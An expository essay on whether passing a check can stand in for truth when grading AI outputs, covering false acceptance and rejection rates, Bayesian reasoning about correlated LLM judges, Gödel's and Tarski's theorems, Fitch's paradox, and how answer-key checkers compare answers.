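# Whether checkability can stand in for truth when grading AI factual and mathematical outputs

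## What it means for a claim to be true and for it to be checked

Grading an AI system's output means deciding which of its claims to accept. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. The grader, a person or a program, usually cannot observe directly whether a claim is true, and so applies a check, which is a procedure that takes the claim, with or without supporting material, and accepts or rejects it. A claim is checkable when the grader has the resources to carry out at least one available check on it. In benchmarks, citation tools and much of model training, passing a check stands in for being true.

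One mathematical claim and one factual claim will serve as examples. The mathematical one concerns the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939. It is about polynomial maps, rules that send one point to another by means of polynomials in the point's coordinates. Every such map has a Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, a map whose determinant is a nonzero constant always has a polynomial inverse. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, which he had found, as van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, recounts, with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5:

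$$f_1 = (1+xy)^3z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)$$
$$f_2 = y + 3x(1+xy)^2z + 3xy^2(4+3xy)$$
$$f_3 = 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z$$

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) lists three points, $(0,0,-\frac14)$, $(1,-\frac32,\frac{13}2)$ and $(-1,\frac32,\frac{13}2)$, that the map sends to the same point, $(-\frac14,0,0)$, so it has no inverse. These facts about the polynomials make the claim true, and they held before anyone wrote the map down. A grader can confirm by substitution that the three points have the same image. At the second point, for instance, $f_3 = 2 + \frac92 - \frac{13}2 = 0$. The determinant takes longer to expand, but *A five-variable counterexample to the Hessian conjecture* (2026) notes that a reader can check the whole refutation by hand. Van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, could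 not at first see how anyone had found the map, but he did not need to know that to see that it worked.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) uses the running example of a chatbot that says George Harrison was 25 when his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, was released. The claim is true because Harrison was born in February 1943 and the album came out in November 1968. A grader cannot observe either event now, but can find a record of both dates and subtract. A Wikipedia paragraph with the two dates gives 25. If the paragraph had misprinted the birth year as 1934, the same check, done correctly, would have given 34.

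### True, provable, supported, accepted

The misprint already separates two properties that people often run together, and there are four to keep apart.

On the ordinary view, a claim is true if it matches the way things are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as the basic idea of the correspondence theory of truth. Some philosophers have instead defined truth in terms of verification, for example as what inquirers would accept in the ideal limit of inquiry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on deflationism (2021) lists this definition among the traditional proposals.

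A claim is provable if it follows from stated axioms by stated rules. Whether it is provable depends on the axioms but not on anyone having found the proof, so the failure of the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions was as provable in 1939 as it is today. If the axioms are true and the rules never lead from truth to falsehood, everything provable is true. It does not follow that everything true is provable. A true claim about Harrison's age, for example, is not provable in this sense, because no axioms of mathematics mention him.

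A source's support for a claim is called attribution. Rashkin and colleagues test for it by asking whether a generic hearer who has read the source would affirm "According to P, s", where P is the source and s the claim. They deliberately do not judge whether s is a fact, and they leave the quality of the source to other evaluations. In *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, van Deemter (2024) makes the same distinction between support and truth for programs that turn data into text. If the data list a restaurant as Italian and cheap, the output "an affordable Italian restaurant" follows from the input even if the restaurant actually serves other food. When a model answers an open question, there is no such input, so the evaluator has to judge whether the answer is true, which is harder.

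Grading tools blur the distinction between a claim being true and being checked. A prompt in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) describes the grading model as "an expert fact-checker evaluating factual accuracy" but tells it to judge only whether the content of a web page supports the claims. Under that rule, the model should give 0 to a true claim with the wrong link and 1 to a false claim that accurately repeats an error on the cited page.

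Last, a claim is accepted if some grader has passed it under that grader's rules. In a pilot study on advertisements, van Deemter encourages annotators to accept sentences like "This place has an amazing atmosphere" because nobody could easily prove them false in court, even though nothing in the data supports them. Graders can also differ over the same claim at the same time, although their disagreement does not change whether it is true. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), declared full confidence in it. In December, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026),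 the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize, and the mathematician James Maynard observed that no human yet fully understood the argument.

### The kinds of check

Graders of AI output use six main kinds of check.

- With an answer key, the grader compares the model's answer with a stored reference answer.
- With a computation, the grader tests the claim directly, as by putting three points into Alpöge's map.
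- With a formal proof, the model or a person writes the argument as code in a proof assistant such as Lean, whose small core, the kernel, accepts or rejects it.
- With a written proof, a judge reads the argument in ordinary mathematical prose; in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), a test of AI systems on ten research problems, two or three expert referees read each of 39 solutions.
- With an independent source, the grader looks for a document or record that bears on the claim and does not derive from the model.
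- With indirect evidence, the grader falls back on signs that tend to go with truth, such as whether a model repeats an answer when asked again or whether its forecasts come true.

### Soundness and completeness

Any check can go wrong in two ways. A false acceptance passes a false claim, and a false rejection fails a true one (papers usually call these false positives and false negatives). *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) includes an example of each. A language model used as a judge accepted a malformed solution to a sum whose value is −50, and a rule-based checker rejected 0.028672 because its answer key gave the same number as the fraction 448/15625.

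A check is sound to the extent that it rejects false claims, and complete to the extent that it accepts true ones. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a theoretical paper on how unreliable problem-solvers can combine into reliable ones, uses β for completeness, the probability that the check accepts a claim given that it is true, and α for the false-acceptance rate, the probability that it accepts a claim given that it is false. Soundness is then 1 − α. The paper on noisy rewards reports 168 false positives among 500 items as a rate of 33.6%, which is a share of all items. α would be higher, because it is 168 divided by the number of wrong answers alone.

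A check that never accepts a false claim can still fail to confirm many true ones. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) describes a language model that tries to prove that a given input and output satisfy a program's specification, with the proof assistant Rocq checking every attempt. The chance of a valid proof is zero if the pair violates the specification, and somewhere between 0 and 1 if the pair satisfies it. A valid proof therefore establishes that the pair satisfies the specification, but a failure to find one may only mean that the model was not good enough at finding proofs.

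### What a pass is worth

Suppose a grader accepts 95% of true claims and 10% of false ones. If about half of the claims it grades are true, a claim that passes is about 90% likely to be true. That probability rises or falls with the share of claims that are true.

A grader that passes 95% of true claims and 10% of false ones can pass mostly true claims or mostly false ones, depending on how many of the claims it grades are true. If half of 2,000 claims are true, it passes 950 of the 1,000 true claims and 100 of the 1,000 false ones, so about 90% of the 1,050 passed claims are true. If only 5% of the 2,000 are true, it passes 95 of the 100 true claims and 190 of the 1,900 false ones, so 33% of the 285 passed claims are true.

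Bayes' rule gives the general relation, and it is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{false})}$$

When a claim passes, the posterior odds that it is true equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio β/α, which for this grader is 0.95/0.10 = 9.5. Prior odds of 1 to 1 become 9.5 to 1, a probability of about 90%, while prior odds of 1 to 19 become 0.5 to 1, or about 33%. A fail multiplies the prior odds by (1 − β)/(1 − α), which here is 0.05/0.90, or 1/18.

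| Share of claims true beforehand | True, given one pass | True, given two independent passes | True, given one fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 51% |
| 50% | 90% | 99% | 5% |
| 5% | 33% | 83% | 0.3% |

When nearly all of a system's claims are true, about half of the claims this grader rejects are also true (top right cell).

The 5% share is illustrative, but the prior for claimed solutions of hard open problems could plausibly be that low. Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that in a study of 700 Erdős problems, Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia solved four open problems on its own, under 1% of the problems tried. The formula requires the share of true claims among those a grader receives, which can be much higher if a system submits nothing when it is stuck. Selecting results before release also changes the prior. Liu reports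 that OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts of October 2026 came from about 4,000 attempted problems. About half were unverified at release, and within days three had been withdrawn and fourteen revised. A prior cannot yet be estimated from these figures. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) presents its tally of AI results as evidence about claims, because experts may still find an error in a paper or an earlier solution. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) fixed the number of problems by choosing 68 open ones in advance, with a budget of $300 each and formal verification of every solution.

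A strong enough check can make accepted answers reliable even when the prior is low. *FormaFin* (2026) checks answers to questions about debt covenants, the financial conditions in loan agreements, against the result of a formula that a separate model derives from the agreement. One untuned model answered only 24.1% of the questions correctly, yet 99.0% of its accepted answers were correct. Raising the odds from about 0.32 to 99 takes a likelihood ratio of roughly 300, nearly all of which has to come from a low α. Perfect completeness would add almost nothing to our example grader, which accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Its ratio would rise from 9.5 to 10, and the share of its accepted answers that are correct would rise from 33% to 34%.

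The formula also assumes that α and β, measured on earlier claims, still hold for the claims being graded, but they may not. Measured rates vary widely between graders, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a judge whose false-acceptance rate averaged 80.6% on single symbols and stock opening phrases.

### A second check

If a claim that passes one check has only a 33% chance of being true, the obvious remedy is to check it again. If the second check has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, passing it multiplies the odds that the claim is true by another 9.5, from 0.5 to 4.75, or a probability of 83%. In the example of 2,000 claims, the second check passes about 90 of the 95 remaining true claims and only 19 of the 190 remaining false ones.

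Two checks are independent if passing the first makes a false claim no likelier to pass the second, and the same holds for true claims. If the second check repeats the first one's errors, all 190 false claims pass again, along with all 95 true ones, and the share of passing claims that are true stays at 33%. If the second check is partly independent, and passes 95% of the remaining true claims but also half of the remaining false ones, its ratio is only 1.9 and the share rises to 49%. Aksu's general result is that checks that use the same signal are redundant, and their effective ratio falls towards 1.

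Language models used as judges commonly make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges and concluded that the ten carry about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Aksu's formula for the effective size of a committee, $n/(1+(n-1)\gamma)$ with γ the correlation, gives the same figure. Its ceiling is 1/γ, so at a correlation of 0.21 a committee of any size carries no more information than about five independent judges. Choosing more accurate judges may not help, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the correlation higher among accurate models, as well as among models from the same developer. Adding a different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language-model judges repeated nearly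 all the confident errors of a decision model, though its data could not separate shared training from other causes, such as conventions that the human raters never wrote down.

Two checks can be independent for one kind of error but not for another. For the Riemann proof, several groups ran checkers written in different programming languages, which guards well against a bug in any one of them. But all of those checkers would have passed a valid proof of the wrong theorem. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore listed the correctness of the formal statement as a separate criterion, which relies on expert vetting, and used two more tools to confirm that the proof established that statement.

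Some procedures try to do without a prior. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person puts a series of checks to a model and keeps a running value. Each pass multiplies the value by 1/q, where q bounds the chance that the check, as the person carries it out, passes a false claim. The person accepts the claim once the value reaches 1/δ, which ensures that a false claim is accepted with probability at most δ, however the model adapts its answers. With q at 0.1, two passes are enough for a δ of 1%. This guarantee limits the share of false claims that the person accepts. It does not limit the share of accepted claims that are false to δ, and in the example with the 5% prior that share is still 17% after two passes.

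To calculate that second quantity, a grader needs a prior and error rates, and both have to come from claims whose truth is already known. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), which multiplies the likelihoods of many weak checks in this way, takes its prior from a small set of answers with known labels. Without such a set, the grader is guessing the prior and error rates.

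How probable a claim must be before it is accepted depends on how bad a mistake would be. Chow's rule, which Aksu restates, is to accept a claim only if its probability exceeds $1 - c_{\text{abs}}/c_{\text{err}}$, where $c_{\text{err}}$ is the loss from accepting a falsehood and $c_{\text{abs}}$ the loss from giving no verdict. If the first loss is twenty times the second, the threshold is 95%. Reaching it from a prior of 50% takes a likelihood ratio of 19. From a prior of 5% it takes 361, so even a check that passed every true claim could pass no more than one false claim in 361. For each kind of check, whether a pass justifies treating the claim as true will depend on whether the check tests truth or something close to it, and on whether anyone can know its error rates.

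## Truths that no proof or procedure reaches

A grader who accepts only claims with a formal proof from true axioms will almost never accept a false one. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that this kind of check must leave some true claims unconfirmed, however much time the grader has.

### Gödel's theorem

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference explicit enough for a machine to check whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a step follows the rules. The system is consistent if no statement and its negation can both be proved in it. Every consistent formal system that includes enough elementary arithmetic has statements in its language that can be neither proved nor refuted in it. This is the first incompleteness theorem, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*.

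The theorem depends on all of its conditions. "Enough arithmetic" can be as little as seven axioms about adding one, addition and multiplication, but the theorem no longer applies without multiplication. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger showed that the theory of addition alone is complete, meaning that every statement in its language is either provable or refutable. An inconsistent system is trivially complete because every statement is provable in it. Declaring every truth of arithmetic an axiom would also give a complete system, but no machine could check whether a given statement was one of its axioms.

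For a system F that meets the conditions, the unprovable sentence comes from the following construction.

1. Give every formula and every proof in F a code number, by a mechanical rule.
2. A machine can check whether a given sequence of formulas is a proof. The relation "x is the code of a proof of the formula with code y" is therefore a relation between numbers that F's own language can express, and F can settle every particular case of it. Write Prov(y) for "some number x is the code of a proof of formula y".
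3. For any property of numbers that F's language can express, one can mechanically build a sentence that is provably equivalent, in F, to the statement that its own code number has that property. Applied to the property of not being provable, this gives a sentence G with

$$F \vdash G \leftrightarrow \neg\mathrm{Prov}(\ulcorner G\urcorner)$$

where $\ulcorner G\urcorner$ is the code of G and $F \vdash$ means "it is provable in F that".

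4. Suppose G had a proof. F could verify that proof, so Prov(⌜G⌝) would be provable, and with it, by the equivalence, the negation of G. F would be inconsistent.
5. Suppose instead that the negation of G had a proof. Then it would be provable that some number is the code of a proof of G. But G has no proof, so for each number in turn it is also provable that this number is not such a code. Gödel ruled this out by assuming slightly more than consistency, and in 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a different sentence for which consistency is enough.

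If F is consistent, G is also true, because G is equivalent to the statement that no number codes a proof of G in F, and no such number exists.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that any statement that is unprovable in one system is provable in another, if only in the system that adds it as an axiom. The theorem therefore does not show, as people often think, that some truths cannot be proved at all. Adding G to F gives a larger system that proves G but has a Gödel sentence of its own. Goodstein's theorem, which says that certain sequences of whole numbers always end at zero, is a more natural example. Reuben Goodstein proved it in 1944, and in 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that it has no proof in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. A grader limited to those axioms could never confirm Goodstein's theorem, while one who also accepted set theory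 could have done so since 1944.

The usual axioms of set theory, Zermelo–Fraenkel with the axiom of choice (ZFC), are more than enough for all ordinary mathematics. Yet some truths of arithmetic cannot be proved from these axioms, and proving those truths would require methods that mathematicians do not now regard as conclusive.

Two further theorems limit what a formal system can prove about the truth of its own theorems. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Martin Löb's 1955 theorem shows that such a system F can prove "if A is provable in F, then A" only if it can already prove A. A grader who takes a formal proof to establish truth therefore relies on a confidence in the axioms that must come from outside them.

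### Truth and procedures

Alfred Tarski's theorem shows directly that truth and provability differ. Suppose the language of arithmetic had a formula Tr(x) that held of exactly the codes of true sentences. Step 3 of Gödel's construction, applied to "not Tr", would give a sentence L equivalent to ¬Tr(⌜L⌝). Since Tr picks out the truths, L would also be equivalent to Tr(⌜L⌝), a contradiction. So no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth. But Prov defines provability in F, so the true sentences are not the same set as the provable ones. If everything provable in F is true, then some true sentence is unprovable in F. Gödel took this route first, in 1930, and then rewrote the argument without the notion of truth, which some of the philosophers around him in Vienna thought suspect or even nonsensical.

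*The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics* (Tarski, 1944) distinguishes the object language, whose sentences are true or false, from the metalanguage used to discuss them. Set theory can serve as a metalanguage that defines truth for arithmetic, but defining truth for set theory requires a still richer language.

A grader might hope for a procedure that sorts true from false without going through proofs. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers*, proved that no machine can determine, for every formula of first-order logic, whether the formula is provable. For each computing machine he built a formula that is provable exactly when the machine at some point prints a 0. A general test for provability would thus be a general test for whether machines ever print a 0, and he had already shown that no machine can perform that test. (For the same reason no machine can decide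 in general whether two formal statements are provably equivalent, which limits automatic checks of translations into Lean.)

Turing noted that his result differed from Gödel's, but the two are connected. If, for every formula, either it or its negation were provable, a machine could list all the proofs until it reached a proof of one or the other.

Truth in arithmetic is not decidable either. Any set of numbers that a machine can decide has an arithmetical formula that defines it, but by Tarski's theorem no such formula defines the set of true sentences, coded as numbers. Undecidability arises even for quite simple questions, such as whether a polynomial equation has whole-number solutions. The equation $x^2+y^2=2$ has four, counting negative ones, and $x^2+y^2=3$ has none. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof, begun by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, that no general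 method determines whether such equations have whole-number solutions. It follows that in every suitable system, some equations without solutions cannot be proved to have none.

### Why a counterexample is easier to confirm

Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 28 is the sum of 5 and 23. If it is false, a grader given a counterexample could confirm it by subtracting each prime up to half of that number and checking that no remainder is prime. This computation might be long, but it is finite and amounts to a proof even in the seven-axiom system. If the conjecture is true, no such computation settles it, because checking the even numbers one by one never ends, and no particular system is guaranteed to contain a proof.

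A proof that Peano arithmetic cannot refute Goldbach's conjecture would also prove the conjecture true, because if it were false, Peano arithmetic could refute it. The same reasoning showed that Gödel's sentence is true.

The Jacobian conjecture was also a universal claim, and Alpöge's map and three points were enough to refute it. Had the conjecture been true, no number of maps that satisfied it would have proved it. Claims that something exists have the opposite asymmetry. One solution proves that an equation has a solution, but no finite search through the whole numbers can by itself prove that it has none. The claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2 can't be proved by any single pair or refuted by any single gap between pairs.

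By 2014 Tomás Oliveira e Silva and colleagues had tested Goldbach's conjecture for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding an exception. This kind of test never rejects a true universal claim, but it accepts a false one if the first exception lies beyond the range tested. Nobody knows how to measure the chance of that happening for a false claim, which is the test's false-acceptance rate.

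### The continuum hypothesis

Two infinite sets have the same size if their members can be paired off one to one. Georg Cantor showed in 1874 that, in this sense, there are more real numbers than whole numbers. The continuum hypothesis is the claim that no set of real numbers has a size in between. In 1938 Gödel proved that if ZFC is consistent, it remains consistent when the hypothesis is added, and in 1963 Paul Cohen proved the same for the hypothesis's negation. So if ZFC is consistent, the hypothesis can be neither proved nor refuted in it.

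If Goldbach's conjecture cannot be refuted, it must be true, because any counterexample would be a number that a grader could check by computation. The same argument does not work for the continuum hypothesis, because a counterexample would be an infinite set of real numbers, which a grader cannot check this way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Continuum Hypothesis* describes two views on whether the hypothesis has an answer. Pluralists such as Cohen hold that it has none, so mathematicians may adopt either the hypothesis or its negation as an axiom. Non-pluralists such as Gödel think there is an answer that the current axioms are too weak to capture. Gödel proposed adding large cardinal axioms, which assert that certain enormous infinite sets exist. These settled many other independent questions, but later results showed that the standard large cardinal axioms cannot settle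 the continuum hypothesis. The set theorist Hugh Woodin has built a case that the hypothesis is false, but there is a parallel, partly conjectural case that it is true.

If pluralists hold that a statement of set theory is true only if it is provable in ZFC, they must accept that "ZFC is consistent" is neither true nor false, although Gödel's and Cohen's results both assume it. They can avoid this by applying their view only to questions like the continuum hypothesis and accepting that the rest of set theory has definite answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews the best-developed version of this position and concludes that pluralists still need a better one, because this version conflicts with its own assumptions, given Woodin's theorems and a conjecture for which there is good evidence. That is a problem for one formulation, and it does not show that the continuum hypothesis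 has a truth value. A grader can still mark "the continuum hypothesis is unprovable in ZFC" as true, given that ZFC is consistent. An answer key that listed the hypothesis itself as true or false would assume an answer to a disputed question.

### Proofs too long to find or read

A statement can be provable even though its shortest proof is too long to write out. A small change to Gödel's construction gives an example. Build a sentence S that is equivalent, in F, to "S has no proof in F shorter than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols". If S had such a proof, F could verify it, and the negation of S would also be provable. So if F is consistent, S has no short proof, which makes it true. S is also provable, because there are only finitely many strings of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, and a proof can check each one and show that none is a proof of S. But every proof of S has at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, more than the number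 of atoms in the observable universe.

Finding a proof can be hard even when the proof is short. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of length 100. Mathematicians and AI systems do not search blindly, but nobody knows a method that finds every short proof efficiently. Whether such a method exists is the open problem known as P versus NP.

In practice, graders arguably stop because they run out of time or money, as they usually do, and not because of the incompleteness Gödel proved. The statements that come up in ordinary mathematics almost never turn out to be independent of ZFC. Running time is also a serious obstacle in theories that are complete. Presburger's theory of addition is complete and a machine can decide every statement in it, but in 1974 Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved that any procedure for doing so must sometimes take a number of steps that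 grows doubly exponentially with the length of the statement.

Reading a proof is often less work for a machine than for a person, as with the Riemann proof. Interactive proofs, in which a grader questions a prover instead of reading everything, can further reduce the work of checking.

The reply is right about most grading, but the two limits are related. Suppose a formula could take the length of any provable statement and give an upper bound on the length of its shortest proof. A machine could then decide whether a statement was provable by trying every string up to that bound. No machine can decide this for every statement in a consistent system with enough arithmetic, so a grader has no computable point at which it can stop searching and conclude that no proof exists. A long failed search also doesn't show whether the statement has no proof or has one too long to have been found. Cantor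 and David Hilbert both struggled to settle the continuum hypothesis, and decades passed before anyone knew that the accepted axioms could not settle it.

### Ayer's verification principle

Gödel's and Tarski's results leave a gap between truth and provability in any one system. Some philosophers have denied that there is any general gap between truth and checking. In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), A. J. Ayer argued that a sentence has factual meaning only if some possible observation would be relevant to whether it is true. In 1936 nobody could look at the far side of the moon, but "there are mountains on the far side of the moon" was meaningful because people knew what observation would settle it. Ayer thought that much of metaphysics failed this test, and that its sentences were neither true nor false. He exempted logic and mathematics, whose truths he considered analytic, or true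 because of what their symbols mean.

The best-known objection is that the principle fails its own test. No observation bears on whether meaning requires verifiability, and the principle does not seem to follow from the ordinary meaning of the word "meaning". In the 1946 second edition, Ayer replied that he intended the principle as a definition, though not an arbitrary one. Rudolf Carnap's approach suggests a similar reply, that the principle is a proposal about which language to use in science and should be judged by its usefulness. Both replies remove the contradiction but weaken the principle, because a metaphysician can reject a definition or a proposal without making a mistake.

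The principle was also hard to state precisely. Ayer's first version counted a statement as verifiable if, together with other premises, it implied some observation that the other premises did not imply alone. But "the Absolute is lazy", combined with "if the Absolute is lazy, this is white", implies "this is white", so any statement can pass the test. Ayer revised the test in 1946, and in 1949 the logician Alonzo Church showed that, for any statement, either it or its negation still counted as verifiable.

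According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Putnam argued from Gödel's theorems that some mathematical truths are not analytic, on one natural understanding of the term. Since observation does not verify them either, they would fit neither of Ayer's two classes, the analytic and the empirically verifiable.

### Truth as provability in principle

Intuitionists hold that only a construction that proves a mathematical statement can make it true. Michael Dummett extended the idea beyond mathematics, holding that any truth must be one that somebody could in principle verify. He argued that speakers must show their understanding of a sentence in how they use it, and that nobody could show in this way that they grasped a condition that might hold without anyone being able to tell. Realists answer that speakers do show this when they understand the parts of a sentence and how the parts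 combine.

For intuitionists, "true" means provable in principle. Gödel's theorem does not refute this view, because they do not equate provability with provability in one formal system, and they can accept the argument outside F that shows G to be true if F is consistent. The view does require a change in logic. No one has a proof or refutation of Goldbach's conjecture, or a method guaranteed to produce one, so intuitionists do not assert that it is either true or false. They also reject the step from "not not p" to p.

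A theory that defines truth as verifiability may not capture the ordinary concept of truth. Tarski remarks in *Truth and Proof* that pragmatic and coherence theories seem exclusively normative and have little connection with how people actually use the word "true". One could say the same of the verifiability theory.

### Fitch's paradox

Such theories appear to imply that every truth is knowable. Frederic Fitch published a proof in 1963 that if every truth is knowable, every truth is in fact known. He learned of it in 1945 from an anonymous referee, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002) identified as Church.

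Kp means "someone at some time knows that p", ◇ means "it is possible that" and □ means "it is necessary that". The knowability principle is that p → ◇Kp for every p. Suppose p is a truth that nobody ever learns, for example that George Harrison had an even number of hairs on his head on the day *Wonderwall Music* came out.

1. p ∧ ¬Kp. This is the assumption that p is true and nobody ever knows it.
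2. (p ∧ ¬Kp) → ◇K(p ∧ ¬Kp). This applies the knowability principle to the whole of line 1.
3. ◇K(p ∧ ¬Kp), from lines 1 and 2.
4. K(p ∧ ¬Kp). Suppose this, in order to refute it.
5. Kp ∧ K¬Kp, because anyone who knows a conjunction knows both parts.
6. Kp ∧ ¬Kp, because whatever someone knows is true.
7. ¬K(p ∧ ¬Kp), since line 4 led to a contradiction.
8. □¬K(p ∧ ¬Kp), because the proof of line 7 used only logical principles.
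9. ¬◇K(p ∧ ¬Kp), which contradicts line 3.
10. There is no p such that p ∧ ¬Kp, since the assumption in line 1 leads to a contradiction.
11. p → Kp for every p: every truth is known.

Somebody could have counted the hairs and known that the number was even. But nobody could know both that the number was even and that nobody ever knows it, because knowing the first part would make the second part false.

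W. D. Hart and Colin McGinn argued in 1976 that the proof refutes verificationism. Timothy Williamson agrees that it is an embarrassment to theorists who had overlooked a simple counterexample, not a paradox. Others find it strange that such a short proof could erase the difference between what people could know and what they do know, and they have tried to block it.

Intuitionists can stop at line 10, because the step to line 11 needs the rule that they reject. This leaves them with the weaker p → ¬¬Kp, which Dummett came to regard as the best expression of his view. It still implies that if nobody ever knows that p, then p is false. This is tolerable in mathematics, where "nobody ever knows" can mean that a proof is impossible, but much less plausible for Harrison's hair. If nobody ever knows whether the number of hairs was even, it follows both that it was not even and that it was not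 not even, which is a contradiction. Intuitionists therefore have to deny that there are any undecided statements. They may add that not every statement is decided, which their logic allows, but Jonathan Kvanvig objects that they have given no reason to prefer that wording to the ordinary one.

Dorothy Edgington changes the principle instead. On her version, if p is actually true, then someone in our situation or another possible one could know that p is actually true. Someone in a situation where the hairs were counted could know that in our situation the number was even and nobody knew it. Williamson asks how a thinker with no causal connection to our situation could have thoughts about it in particular. He also points out that "p is actually true" is necessarily true if true at all, so her principle places no limit on contingent truths.

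Neil Tennant restricts the principle to statements that one can suppose known without contradiction, which excludes Fitch's conjunction (line 1). Critics call this ad hoc. Tennant answers that realists and anti-realists disagree about whether a subject matter could make some truths unknowable, and that Fitch's conjunction is unknowable only because of its logical form. Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno then derived the same result, that every truth is known, without using the conjunction. They assume that a statement is true whenever it is possible to know it, and that anyone who knows something knows that they know it. If p is true, it is possible to know p, and so possible to know that someone knows p. By the first assumption, someone does know p. Dummett at one point proposed limiting the principle to basic statements and defining the truth of compound statements in terms of their parts.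 This excludes Fitch's conjunction, but also many compound statements that people can plainly know.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no consensus on where Fitch's proof goes wrong, if it does. Anyone who keeps classical logic and accepts each step must conclude that if even one truth is never learned, not every truth is knowable.

### What a grader may infer when no check exists

None of these positions lets a grader mark a claim false just because nobody has found a check or has the resources to run one. For a realist, the lack of a check does not change the claim's probability, and a failed search lowers it only slightly if the search was unlikely to succeed. Suppose a system finds proofs for 5% of true claims and never for a false one. If it fails on a claim that had a 50% probability of being true, that probability falls only to 49%. A realist can infer more when someone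 has shown that a check is impossible and the claim has the right form. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is true if it has no refutation in Peano arithmetic, and a certain equation has no solution if Peano arithmetic contains no proof that it has one.

Ayer would let a grader dismiss a claim as factually meaningless if it was not analytic and no possible observation bore on it. A claim dismissed for that reason should not count as an error. A claim about an unrecorded event, or one whose only source is behind a paywall, cannot be dismissed this way, because a grader can say what would settle it.

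An intuitionist who has neither a proof nor a refutation of a claim may not call it true or false, or even assert that it is one or the other. The intuitionist may call the claim false if someone shows that no proof is possible by any means, but showing that it has no proof in ZFC is not enough. A pluralist about the continuum hypothesis would also withhold a verdict, because in the pluralist's view the question has no answer until someone specifies the axioms.

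## Checking an answer against a key or by computation

Most questions in mathematics benchmarks have a short answer that their writers already know, so a program can compare a model's answer with the key, and nobody has to read the solution. An answer that matches the key is true only if the key is correct, and a model can reach a true answer by invalid reasoning.

### From a written solution to a verdict

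The program first has to find the answer. A solution can be pages long, so the prompt usually tells the model where to put its result. The rule-based checker in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* takes the contents of the last box that the model prints. The program then normalises what it has found, for instance by deleting spaces and by treating different typesetting commands for the same fraction alike. Finally it compares the result with the key, in one or more of these ways:

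- String comparison accepts only identical text.
- Numerical comparison evaluates both expressions and accepts them if the values are equal or differ by less than a set tolerance.
- Symbolic comparison uses a computer algebra program to simplify the difference between the two expressions, and accepts if nothing is left. This matches $(a+5)(b+2)$ with $ab+2a+5b+10$.
- A language model reads the question and the answer, usually with the key, and gives a verdict.

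Symbolic comparison cannot always determine whether two expressions are equal. In 1968 Daniel Richardson proved that no program can decide whether an expression is zero everywhere for all expressions built from a variable, the rational numbers, π, ln 2 and the sine, exponential and absolute-value functions. A symbolic grader therefore needs a time limit and a rule for answers it has not resolved by then.

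Whether a checker accepts a correct answer can depend on how it compares the answer with the key. One problem asks for the probability that exactly four of seven islands have treasure, if each has it with probability 1/5. The key is $35\times(1/5)^4\times(4/5)^3 = 448/15625$, and the answer 0.028672 was rejected. The two are exactly equal, because 15625 is a power of 5 and the decimal therefore terminates. A numerical comparison accepts the decimal, but a string comparison rejects it. The paper describes its checker as testing numerical equality, so the rejection it prints as an example presumably came from a stricter exact-match setting.

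In the paper's example of a false acceptance, a judge accepted a wrong solution to the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which equals −50. The model miscopied the sum and then printed one empty box after another, so a program that extracts the last box would have found nothing to compare. According to the paper, the judge receives the problem and the solution, with no mention of a key, so it may have had to work out the answer itself.

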